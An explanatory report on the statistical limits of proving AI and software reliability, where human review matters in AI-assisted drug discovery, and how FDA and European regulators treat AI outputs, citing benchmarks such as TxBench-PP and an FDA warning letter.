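Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a death rate of that size to within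 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

With a larger fleet, testing would take less time. At the same speed, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. Injuries are also much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. A comparison with human drivers is therefore feasible, and a similar comparison may be feasible when medicines regulators ask that a model at least match the process it replaces. The aviation limit is much harder to test. At 25 miles an hour, the human death rate is about one per 3.7 million hours, and the aviation limit of one per billion hours is some 270 times stricter. A thousand machines running without a break would take about 340 years to log 3 billion hours.

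In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA examined two ways of getting round the problem. One is a *reliability growth model*, which predicts future failures from the intervals between past ones as programmers find and fix faults. Butler and Finelli concluded that these models still require far too much testing. A program that has improved from one failure every ten hours to one every thousand still has to improve a millionfold, and the trend so far is weak evidence that it will.

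The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, and did so independently, they would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected to the assumption of independence because programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult part of a task. Confirming by experiment that two versions fail together so rarely would take 300 million hours of faultless running, which is as impractical as the testing this method was meant to replace.

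Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, addressed the question with Bayesian reasoning, which updates an initial belief with evidence. Suppose an observer initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then sees a program run for *t* hours without failing. The observer should put the chance of another *s* hours without failure at *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another thousand, but only about one chance in a million of lasting another billion.

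Both papers concern software that people wrote line by line, but the limit on testing applies equally to a neural network, because the calculation is based only on a system's failures, not on how it works. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, but also acknowledges that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way.

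### Evidence from outside the test

Manufacturers can justify a very low probability of failure for sterilisation without testing millions of items. Testing finished vials would not help them much. If 1 percent of a batch is contaminated, a random sample of 20 vials will contain no contaminated ones 82 percent of the time. The European Medicines Agency therefore holds that testing cannot assure sterility and that a well-designed, validated and controlled process must do so. In its rules for making veterinary medicines, the European Union also rejects relying on end testing alone.

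The process is trustworthy because heat kills microbes at a predictable rate. The *D-value* is the time needed to kill 90 percent of them. Suppose a container holds 100 microbes with a D-value of 1.5 minutes at 121°C. After 12 minutes, or eight D-values, the expected number of survivors is one per million containers. After the standard 15 minutes, it is one per 100 million. For other steam cycles, manufacturers check the prediction with temperature sensors and heat-resistant microbes in at least three runs. The agency asks for additional data at lower temperatures because the usual relationship between heat and microbe death may not hold there.

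No comparable law connects a neural network's errors on a thousand familiar cases with its errors on the next billion. Developers can still use other evidence, which strengthens the case to different degrees.

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system's reliability before they test it. Suppose experience with similar systems justifies 90 percent confidence that a new one almost never fails, leaving a 10 percent chance that it fails once in 1,000 cases. After 3,000 faultless cases, that 10 percent falls to about half a percent. If the 10 percent chance is instead that the system fails once in a million cases, the same test leaves it almost unchanged, because even the worse system would nearly always pass. Nearly all the confidence must then come from the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but did not think it helps enough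 to support claims of the highest reliability.

**Restricted operating conditions.** Pappas said that safety engineers restrict where a system may work until it is safe enough, whereas machine learning researchers aim for a model that works everywhere. A hospital could limit its dosing system to adults with normal kidneys and block any dose outside a range set by its pharmacists. A representative test is easier to assemble with fewer kinds of patient. The dose block is a simple program, and the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing can suit simple systems, though it may be impossible or impractical for complex ones. If the hospital reliably recognises the patients for whom it must not use the system, these restrictions limit how far wrong a dose can be, though they do not make the model right more often.

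**Evidence from design.** Engineers can design a system so that several testable claims replace one that is impossible to test. If a model makes a dangerous error in one case in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses one in 1,000 dangerous errors, only one case in a million goes wrong, as long as their failures are independent. Testing them separately would require about 3,000 faultless cases from the model and about 3,000 dangerous errors caught in a row by the monitor, whereas testing them together would require 3 million faultless cases. But if the monitor misses one in ten of the model's errors, perhaps because both learned from the same data, one case in 10,000 goes wrong. Butler and Finelli's objection therefore applies here too. A developer can answer it only by examining what the two parts have in common, and the FAA advises aircraft manufacturers to do this for risks ranging from fires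 and leaks to shared design errors. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends starting earlier, by keeping the number of interacting parts low and their failures simple enough to analyse. The FAA also accepts disciplined development methods for complex systems that cannot be tested exhaustively.

Aviation is the best evidence that this combination can work. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because it judges that the safety airliners have achieved in service remains acceptable. But that record accumulated only after the aircraft entered service, and it supports the fail-safe designs and engineering judgment as much as the figures. A developer of a new kind of AI system has no such record to rely on.

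### When the model or its inputs change

A test result applies to one version of a system under particular conditions. Suppose a dosing model has passed 3,000 cases without an error, and its developer then releases an update. If the new version gives a different answer in 1 percent of cases, every one of those answers might be wrong, so its error rate could be as high as 1.1 percent. In general:

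Error rate of the new version ≤ error rate of the old version + share of cases in which their answers differ

To retest an updated model with less expert work, the developer can run the old and new versions on a large number of cases without knowing the right answers, and have experts examine only the cases where the versions disagree. A hospital cannot do this if its supplier replaces the model without telling the hospital.

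At a minimum, the FAA expects the manufacturer to assess how any change to a certified airliner affects the existing safety analysis. Sometimes a simple statement that the analysis still applies is enough, but a major redesign may need a new plan for showing that the aircraft complies.

Test results can also go out of date even when the software stays the same. If 2 percent of the patients at a new hospital are of a kind the test never included, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 2.1 percent. The National Academies describe a machine learning system that flew a drone and beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outperformed the system, because what it had learned did not carry over.

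Dietterich recommends an outer loop that detects unfamiliar inputs, followed by collecting new data, retraining the model and revalidating it. Revalidation is essential because retraining produces a new model, which may perform worse than the old one on familiar cases.

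## Which steps in drug discovery and development need a human check?

Drug developers most need a human check when an AI output replaces an experiment or when the next step is giving the drug to people. If the output only decides which experiment to run, the experiment will usually expose a mistake more reliably than a reviewer could. The exception is when the AI wrongly rejects a compound, because the compound then doesn't get tested.

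### What an error costs at each step

| Step | A costly AI error | What would expose it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target choice | The target does not drive the disease | Trials of whether the medicine works | Usually years |
| Compound search | A useless compound ranks high | The next laboratory test | Days or weeks |
| Compound search | A good compound ranks low | Usually nothing | Perhaps never |
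| Toxicity prediction | The model clears a toxic compound | Animal studies, human trials or, for rare effects, use after approval | Months to years |
| Choice of candidate | A weak or unsafe compound advances | Animal studies and human trials | Months to years |
| First human dose | The starting dose is too high | The volunteer's reaction | Minutes to days, but after the harm |
| Trial data | The system misreads results or overlooks a side effect | An audit against patients' records, or use after approval | Weeks with an audit, years without |
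| Safety reports | The system dismisses a real warning | More reports of the same harm | After more patients are hurt |

A wrong choice of target takes the longest to discover. A compound can act on its target exactly as intended in the laboratory and still do nothing for patients, and the developer usually learns this only in Phase II, the first trials that mainly test whether a medicine works. Researchers often look for new uses for existing medicines by finding those whose targets lie close to a disease's proteins on a map of protein interactions. Hazra and Anandaram (2026), in *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, point out that closeness does not show that the medicine changes the target's activity in the right direction, or that patients could safely take an effective dose. A pharmacologist can often check both points against existing data before anyone pays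 for a trial.

Some target searches are too large to review in full. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* describes a Stanford project in which AI agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week. In the historical data, drugs were 48 percent more likely to reach the market if their targets were concentrated in particular cell types and behaved like on-off switches. If the agents had misread 7 percent of the trials, about 3,500 entries would be wrong. Random errors would mostly weaken such a pattern, but errors that were more common in failed trials could create a false one. A reviewer could check for this by rereading a few hundred successful and failed trials and comparing the error rates in the two groups. The Stanford team says its findings still need to be tested in experiments and human trials.

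In compound search, a laboratory can check a model's rejections by testing a random sample of them. Suppose the model rejects 100,000 compounds, and the laboratory tests 300 of these at random and finds none active. By the rule of three, up to 1 percent of the rejects, or 1,000 compounds, could still be active. That possibility matters far more to a team that has found nothing than to one with 50 good leads.

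Unlike earlier steps, the first human dose is tested on a person. Scientists calculate the starting dose from laboratory and animal results. They start low, often treat one volunteer before the others, and raise the dose in steps. These precautions limit how many people an error can hurt, but they may not protect the first volunteer from a dose that is ten times too high. A second scientist should therefore calculate the dose from the raw results without seeing the AI's answer.

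Errors in trial data can make a medicine look better or worse than it is. In December 2025, the FDA qualified an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials, according to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026). If 50 percent of treated patients and 30 percent of untreated patients improve, a system that misreads 7 percent of biopsies in both groups would produce measured rates of 50 and 32.8 percent, shrinking the difference from 20 points to about 17. If the system misreads the two groups differently, it can show a benefit that does not exist. Pathologists who audit a sample of biopsies should draw it from both groups, without knowing which patients received the medicine.

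When an AI system screens reports of side effects, how much its errors matter depends largely on whether they are independent. If 20 reports describe the same new harm and the system wrongly dismisses 7 percent of reports at random, it loses one or two and reviewers can still see the pattern. But if the harm looks unlike anything in its training data, the system may dismiss all 20, and reviewers would miss the pattern entirely. A safety team can guard against this by reading every report of a death and a random sample of the dismissed reports.

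### When a prediction replaces a test

Toxicity predictions are often used only to choose the next test, but the international guideline ICH M7 allows a prediction to replace a test. The guideline covers drug impurities that can damage DNA and so might cause cancer. The standard laboratory test for such damage, the Ames test, exposes bacteria to a substance and counts the mutations.

If a developer has no test result for an impurity, it may predict the result with two complementary computer methods. One applies toxicologists' rules about chemical structures known to cause mutations, and the other uses statistical patterns from past test results. If neither method raises an alert, the developer can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without running the test. If either does, the developer can run the test or keep the impurity at a very low level.

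An expert may also review the predictions, for example when the methods disagree. She might know that compounds closely related to the impurity have tested negative, or that the medicine itself contains the same suspicious structure and has tested negative. She might also notice that an impurity with no alerts is unlike any compound in the data behind either method.

Suppose a company assesses 1,000 impurities, 100 of them mutagenic. The figures in this example are invented. The two methods together miss 10 of the 100 and raise alerts on 270 of the 900 harmless impurities. An expert then reviews every result. She finds 6 of the 10 misses and correctly dismisses 180 of the false alarms, but she also dismisses 5 of the real ones:

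| | Computer methods alone | After expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic impurities cleared | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless impurities flagged | 270 | 90 |
| Chance that a clearance is right | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Chance that a flag is right | 25% | 50.3% |

The review has saved the company 180 unnecessary tests or restrictions. It has done almost nothing for patients, because the expert caught six mutagenic impurities that had been missed but wrongly dismissed five others. The predictive value of a clearance rises mainly because the cleared group now includes more harmless impurities. Evaluations of expert review should therefore report how many mutagenic impurities it lets through, as well as predictive values.

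The base rate changes the picture again. With the same error rates, the chance that a clearance is right would be:

| Share of impurities that are mutagenic | Computer methods alone | After expert review | If the company cleared everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 90% |
| 30% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 70% |

A company that reports 99 percent reliable clearances may have an excellent process, or it may have assessed impurities that were nearly all harmless.

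Wrongly clearing an impurity is serious because later tests are unlikely to reveal the mistake, and clinical trials are too small and too short to detect a slight increase in cancer. The rule-based and statistical methods also share a weakness, because toxicologists derived many of the rules from the same kind of test results that the statistical method learns from. An expert with limited time should start with cleared impurities that do not closely resemble any tested substance. If she finds no other evidence about one of them, she should order the Ames test, because her judgment would lack the same data.

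### How well current agents do

An agent that chooses a drug candidate has to combine evidence from many tests, and agents do not yet do this reliably. *TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks from preclinical pharmacology, the study of how a possible medicine behaves before anyone tests it in people. Each task supplied real laboratory data and required a conclusion that a program could grade. The researchers, at the biology software company LatchBio, ran 16 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) three times on each task, for a total of 4,800 runs.

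The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 with a harness called Pi, succeeded in 59.3 percent of its runs (95 percent confidence interval, 51.1 to 67.6 percent). GPT-5.5 with the same harness came second at 55.3 percent. Of the 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 41 in all three runs, 24 in two, 7 in one and 28 in none. A team that took the majority answer from three runs would be right on about 65 tasks instead of 59. Repeating a run can reveal an unstable answer, but it does not help with the 28 tasks the agent never solved. The study reports no scores for human scientists, so it does not show whether the agents do worse than the people they might replace.

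Reviewers then read 1,834 failed runs. In about two-thirds of them, the agent had examined the data and carried out a plausible analysis but reached the wrong conclusion. In another 12 percent, it had abandoned a correct answer. Where the reviewers could identify a scientific error, 71 percent of the errors were unsuitable methods or badly chosen cutoffs. For example:

- A model had to find the genes that cells need to survive, using data from an experiment that disabled genes one at a time. Some of the molecular guides had cut the DNA in several places. The model did not remove them, so its list filled up with false results.
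- A model had to decide which proteins a compound binds. It kept all 33 that showed any binding, although the data supported only the 8 strongest.
- A model calculated which gene best predicted the response to a drug, then discarded its result in favour of a well-known pairing from the literature.

A reviewer who reads only the conclusion will miss errors like these. She needs to see which data the agent excluded, which measurements it used and where it set the cutoff.

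The agents did better when a task required one calculated value, a yes-or-no answer or a single item than when they had to pick a defensible group from many plausible candidates. Choosing which compounds to pursue is a task of the second kind. Across the models, the average success rate was 57 percent for four types of task that mostly required a single answer and 24 percent for four types that required picking a group.

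Some tasks closely resembled a company's decision to advance or drop a compound. In one, the right answer was to advance nothing, because no compound was both active and safe enough for healthy tissue. The agents got this right in only 36 percent of runs, and their typical error was to advance an unsafe compound because it was active. In another, they had to recognise that a programme deserved to continue, and they did so in 48 percent of runs. Later studies might show that an advanced compound is unsafe, but they probably wouldn't show that a dropped programme was worth continuing, so a person should review decisions to drop a programme as carefully as decisions to advance one.

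A good overall score did not predict success on these decisions. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first overall but last here, with 4 correct runs out of 18, while GPT-5.5 got 15 right. This ranking is rough because it covers only six decisions. The average success rate is also uncertain. Le and colleagues report 35 percent over seven decisions, but their results for six of them add up to 96 correct runs out of 198, or 48 percent, and the seventh had too few runs to explain the difference.

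AI models are also uneven at designing molecules. *SMDD-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 502 design tasks, each with at least one known solution. The best, GPT-5.4, solved 40.2 percent. Most of the tasks involved improving an existing molecule, and GPT-5.4 solved 57.6 percent of those. It solved about 4 percent of the other 162, many of which require an understanding of three-dimensional shape. Most of the grading relied on computer predictions of a molecule's properties, and the models could use the same prediction programs while they worked, so a laboratory would still have to make and test any successful design. Both benchmarks date from the first half of 2026, so newer models may do better.

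In real projects, too, an agent's success depends on the programs it uses. In *From Benchmark to Bench*, Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026) replayed nine past projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca, giving an agent only part of the data and withholding the compounds that the companies made later. The agent reached its goal in six projects, judged by predicted properties. It tended to fail where the prediction programs were unreliable or were applied to molecules outside the range of their training data. In one project, the agent responded to a poor solubility prediction by switching to a different measure of solubility. Its proposals then improved, but the project's scientists should approve such a switch because it changes what counts as success.

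In a blind comparison, four chemists also could not tell the agent's molecules from real ones from the projects. This suggests that the agent proposes reasonable-looking chemistry, but also that looking at a structure is a weak check, since molecules that chemists find equally plausible may behave very differently in the body. A reviewer can do more by checking whether the prediction program was trained on similar molecules, and ordering a laboratory test if it was not.

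### How a small error spreads

An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee is concerned that a wrong answer can become the basis for the next decision.

For example, an agent checking for liver side effects might look up the wrong molecule and find no problems. It could then leave out a liver test, choose related molecules that share the undetected problem, and cite how often they appear in its own shortlist as evidence of safety. A reviewer at the end would see several reasons for confidence, all based on one wrong lookup. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a language model generates later sentences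 that support an early false claim, even though it can identify the claim as false when shown it alone.

Some of these mistakes do not need a human check. When an agent converts a molecule between file formats, a program can confirm after each conversion that it is still the same molecule. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether agents preserve a molecule's identity, and whether they recover from errors or ask for help. The identity check has to compare complete structures, because a program that only counted atoms would accept the wrong isomer, a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement. *Crucible* (2026) analysed 9,587 failed answers from 14 models on chemistry tasks and found that the most common error in analysing results was to give the right formula but the wrong isomer.

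Human review is more useful when a decision relies on looked-up information, such as a decision to leave out a liver test. The reviewer should check the original record because the agent's summary may be wrong.

### What experts add to a search

Even where a later experiment will expose errors, experts can help by choosing better experiments. *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (He, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a search for peptides, short chains of amino acids, that had all the properties a medicine would need. In each of 50 rounds, an algorithm suggested 50 molecules it predicted would succeed and 50 it was most uncertain about. An expert chose 50 of the 100 for testing, and the algorithm learned from the results.

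About 3 percent of the tested molecules were hits when experts made the final choice, compared with 1.4 percent when a fixed rule did. Training the algorithm beforehand on known examples raised the rate without experts to at most 2.6 percent. The search did much worse when people picked the 100 molecules and the algorithm made the final choice, because people knew too little about the huge range of possible molecules.

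The experts also passed over good molecules, more often as the search went on. They chose about 95 percent of the hits among the algorithm's suggestions in the first ten rounds, but only about 70 percent in rounds 31 to 40. He and colleagues attribute the decline to unfamiliarity, since the experts had already picked out the hits that were easy to recognise. A molecule they passed over could come up again in a later round, whereas an ordinary screen that discards rejected compounds would lose it permanently.

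Training the algorithm to imitate the experts' preferences made this worse. The search went faster at first but found fewer hits in the end, probably because the algorithm learned to avoid what the experts did not recognise. A company that trains its system on reviewers' decisions may therefore see fewer disagreements without getting better results, so it should keep some laboratory capacity for molecules the reviewers would reject.

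The benefit also depended on how much the reviewer knew. To simulate different levels of knowledge, the researchers gave a volunteer who knew little about the subject the true answers for all or some of the molecules. The volunteer and the algorithm together found about 80 percent of the hits when the volunteer had all the answers, but about 30 percent when the volunteer had a quarter of them. The algorithm alone found roughly as many as that, so a reviewer who knows that little adds work without improving the search.

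### The case for more autonomy

In *From Prompt to Drug* (2026), Zhavoronkov, Gennert and Shi argue for an automated pipeline in which a scientist describes the medicine she wants and AI systems choose a target, design molecules, direct laboratory robots and plan trials. They say that people introduce errors and biases, and slow the work because separate teams use incompatible software and wait for one another. Two of them work at Insilico Medicine, which develops such systems, and the third at the drug company Eli Lilly, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their argument is still strong for early research, where an automated laboratory might test a doubtful compound faster than a committee could discuss it.

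They would keep some human involvement. They acknowledge that a wrong prediction about a protein can lead to errors in the molecules designed to fit it and then in the plans for a trial. They suggest having several agents check one another, passing each prediction's uncertainty to the next step, and restarting work when results conflict. For the near future, they want human operators to be able to "evaluate, pause, modify, or veto" decisions, with checkpoints before high-stakes steps that affect patients or regulators. They also report that AI tools at their own companies have proposed molecules that were impractical to make, so experts had to filter the results.

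A human veto is enough for most early research. If a pipeline orders compounds overnight and no chemist is there to cancel the bad ones, the company loses some money. Any step that exposes people to a compound, and any decision to abandon a promising programme, needs a checkpoint where the process waits for a person's approval.

AI can speed up drug research, but that is not yet evidence of benefit to patients. Zhavoronkov and colleagues cite an Insilico system that designed inhibitors of a disease-related protein in 21 days. Making and testing them took another 27 days. Singh's most advanced example is a medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI systems found its target and designed the molecule, and the developer had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months instead of the usual three or four years. In a Phase IIa trial, patients' lung function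 improved more at higher doses. But the trial had only 71 patients, and Singh wrote in February 2026 that the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered medicine.

Many more candidates will have to be tested to show whether AI improves the odds of approval. Between 2011 and 2020, 7.9 percent of candidates entering human trials won approval, or about 4 out of 50. If AI made no difference, at least 8 out of 50 AI-designed candidates, twice the usual number, would still succeed by chance about 4 percent of the time. Comparing AI-designed candidates with others would also be difficult, because companies may use AI mainly on diseases or targets where success is more likely anyway.

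## What human review do medicines regulators require?

How much human review medicines regulators want depends on what a company uses AI for. In the United States, FDA's draft guidance on AI does not cover early drug discovery. When a company uses AI to produce evidence about a medicine, FDA wants proof that the model suits the task, and human review is only one way to reduce the risk. In manufacturing, FDA has told one company that a person must clear whatever its AI agents produce. A draft European guideline is stricter in one respect, because it excludes generative AI from critical manufacturing decisions even when a person reviews the output.

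### How FDA weighs AI evidence

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance on AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA makes some of these decisions, such as whether to approve a medicine, and the company makes others, such as whether to release a batch. When it announced the draft, FDA cited its experience with more than 500 submissions since 2016 that included AI.

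The guidance excludes drug discovery, as well as AI that only saves effort, such as by helping to write a submission, provided it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A model can come into scope when its use changes. For example, chemists can use a toxicity model to choose which compounds to make without involving FDA. But if the company later uses the model's predictions to justify running fewer animal studies, it has to show FDA that the predictions are good enough for that purpose.

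FDA proposes seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the risk that the model will lead to a wrong and harmful decision.
4. Plan how to show that the model is good enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
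7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

The risk in step 3 has two parts. *Model influence* is how much weight the model's output carries compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how bad the result of a wrong decision would be, taking into account both how severe the harm is and how likely it is. The company rates the consequence as if it did not know how it would use the model, so it cannot call a decision minor just because a person will check it. FDA illustrates the method with two invented drugs:

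| | Drug A, in a clinical trial | Drug B, in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| What the model does | Predicts each participant's risk of a life-threatening reaction | Checks the fill level of every vial from images |
| Other evidence | None | The company measures a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
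| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

In earlier trials of Drug A, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home. The model alone would identify them, using lab values and other characteristics recorded before the dose.

FDA gives no figures for this example, so suppose that 100 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction and that the model has 93 percent sensitivity and specificity. Based on its predictions, 844 people would go home, and 7 of them would have a life-threatening reaction there. With a more cautious version that has 99 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, 631 people would go home, and one of them would have the reaction. Six fewer people would have the reaction at home, but participants would spend 213 more nights in hospital.

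The guidance sets no minimum accuracy for either version. It calls for stricter acceptance criteria and more detail when the risk is higher, and for a confidence interval with every performance estimate. The test data must also be independent of the data developers used to build the model, for example by coming from a different trial. This could be a demanding standard for Drug A. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 people who had the reaction, all correctly flagged, to show that the model misses fewer than 1 percent of such cases. If one participant in ten has the reaction, the company would need records from about 3,000 participants, and a drug still in trials may not have been given to that many people.

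FDA lists several options for a company whose evidence falls short. The company can test the model more rigorously or train it on more data, add controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or give up the planned use. It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. For Drug A, the company could keep every patient in hospital for six hours and use the model only to decide who stays for the remaining 18. If five of the seven missed reactions began in those six hours, two would still happen at home.

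Adding a doctor is another option, but FDA does not assume that this makes the decision safer. If the context of use includes a human in the loop, the company should evaluate how well the person and model perform together. Testing the model alone would not show whether the doctor would keep some of the seven in hospital, or send home someone the model had correctly flagged.

The Drug B example is less convincing. FDA rates the model's influence as low because the company also measures a sample of vials from each batch. The sample would probably expose a filling machine that underfilled most of the batch, but it would often miss an occasional underfilled vial, just as a sample of 20 usually misses contamination in 1 percent of a batch. For those vials, the model is the main safeguard, so its influence is higher than FDA's rating.

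The FDA guidance is not binding, and companies may satisfy the law in other ways. The US health department's guidance database still listed it as a draft in July 2026.

After approval, FDA sees less of how companies use AI. A company that uses AI to process reports of side effects generally keeps the documentation and shows it to FDA on request, for example during an inspection. The company remains responsible for reporting side effects, whatever technology it uses. EMA and FDA published joint principles on AI in January 2026. According to meeting notes from EMA (2026), the two agencies also run a group on AI in safety monitoring, with the Japanese and Canadian regulators as observers. In June 2026, EMA was still developing its own guidance on the subject.

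### A manufacturer that relied on its AI agent

FDA's manufacturing rules are binding, and in April 2026 the agency applied them to a company's use of AI. In October 2025, FDA had inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan manufacturer of homeopathic products, including some for shingles and genital herpes. The owner told the inspectors that she had used AI agents to write the company's drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product.

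The inspectors found that the company had sold its products without *process validation*, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that she had not known this was required because the AI agent had never told her.

In its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA said that a company using AI to help write documents must check that the documents are accurate and meet the manufacturing rules. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person from that unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

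Review of this kind is better at catching wrong statements than missing ones. A reviewer may read an AI-written procedure line by line and find no errors, even though it omits a required validation step. To notice the omission, the reviewer needs to know what the law requires or compare the document with a list of requirements that did not come from the AI. Purolea's owner could have carefully reviewed and approved every document and still have sold unvalidated products.

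The letter is better evidence of FDA's legal position than of the harm AI can do. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes or reviewing the batch records. Quality Digest argues that these were the real problems and that the findings about AI followed from them. That seems right, because a company whose quality unit did not review batch records would probably not have reviewed procedures written by a consultant either. A lawyer interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said that the letter does not mean FDA opposes AI.

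### Can review shrink as a tool proves itself?

FDA has since repeated the demand for manufacturers in general. Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA centre that regulates most medicines, said that an expert from the quality unit must clear any AI output before anyone acts on it, and that FDA will treat over-reliance on AI as a violation. In National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), lawyers at the firm Epstein Becker Green ask how much review this requires. They argue that the standard might encourage innovation if companies could review less as they proved a tool more reliable. Without a clear answer, quality staff have a reason to review everything thoroughly, because FDA could hold them responsible for anything they miss.

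The lawyers have a point about cost. Suppose an AI tool writes 1,000 documents a year, and a reviewer spends an hour on each and catches 80 percent of the faulty ones. If 7 percent are faulty, she catches 56 a year, or about one for every 18 hours of work. If 0.1 percent are faulty, she catches about one for every 1,250 hours.

But 1,250 hours may be worth spending on some documents. A wrong mixing time in a master production record affects every batch the company makes from it, while a wrong suggestion about how to file a complaint affects only that complaint. The case for cutting review is therefore weakest for documents that govern later work, even when the tool rarely makes mistakes.

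A company would also need evidence that the tool is reliable. To show that fewer than one document in 1,000 is faulty, it would have to check about 3,000 documents without finding a fault, and an update to the tool could make that result obsolete. A company that stopped reviewing after a successful test would lose its best way to notice that the tool had become worse. It could keep checking a random sample, but a small sample will seldom include a rare fault.

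FDA's example suggests that it does not want a person to examine every output of every AI system. In the Drug B factory, the model judges every vial, and the company measures only a sample. The warning letter concerns AI agents that help with quality work such as writing specifications, where a single document can affect every product. Together, the two documents suggest that a person must always approve a factory's rules, while a tested system may apply them to individual vials. But FDA has not drawn that distinction explicitly, and Davis's statement is broad enough to worry a cautious quality manager.

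The lawyers also suggest that FDA could assess AI tools itself, perhaps through a voluntary programme, so that manufacturers would not each have to validate the same tool. As a precedent, FDA has licensed the reagents that manufacturers use to test for bacterial toxins, although it has rarely approved products of this kind. However, an AI tool may perform well on one factory's data and badly on another's, while a reagent does the same job in every factory.

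### Europe's draft rules for AI in manufacturing

The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of inspection agencies, have proposed more detailed guidance in a new annex to their guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). They consulted on the draft, *Annex 22*, from July to October 2025. It covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

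For critical applications, the draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It specifically rules out generative AI and large language models for these applications. Manufacturers may use them for less critical work if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable. Under the draft, assigning someone to review a language model's answers would not make it acceptable for a critical decision.

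Requiring the same answer every time makes a model easier to test, because a company can repeat the test and get the same result. It does not make the answers right. A fixed model that misreads a certain kind of crack will misread it every time. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, identifies other reasons why language models fit the draft badly:

- The draft requires test data that played no part in training. Nobody outside the developer may know what a language model learned from, so a manufacturer cannot easily show that the test was new to it.
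- The draft asks which features of the input led to a decision. A language model can write an explanation afterwards, but that may not be how it reached its answer.
- The draft relies on confidence scores. A language model's probabilities are not reliable measures of whether a statement is true.

These are problems of evidence, so better ways of testing could reduce them.

For models that the draft allows, clauses 3.3 and 10.5 let a company test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision with the model's help. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility when it defines the intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model, the operator may have to review every output.

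This is closer to the sliding scale that the American lawyers want, since a well-tested model may need less review. It also makes clear that review itself takes work. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari says that monitoring the operator is harder than testing the model, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. A signature on each record would show only that somebody approved it, so to show consistency the company might give operators cases whose right answers it knows and check whether their results vary between people or get worse over time.

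Under clause 4.3, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A model that finds 93 percent of cracked vials would pass if human inspectors find 85 percent, but fail if the inspectors find 96 percent. The company therefore has to measure how well its inspectors perform before it can set a target for the model.

It also needs enough test cases to make the comparison. If the model finds 186 of 200 cracked vials, its true sensitivity is probably between 89 and 97 percent, which is above the inspectors' 85 percent. If it finds 19 of 20, its score is higher, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 75 percent. The draft lists sensitivity and specificity among the suitable measures and asks companies to divide the cases into subgroups where relevant, for example by factory or type of defect.

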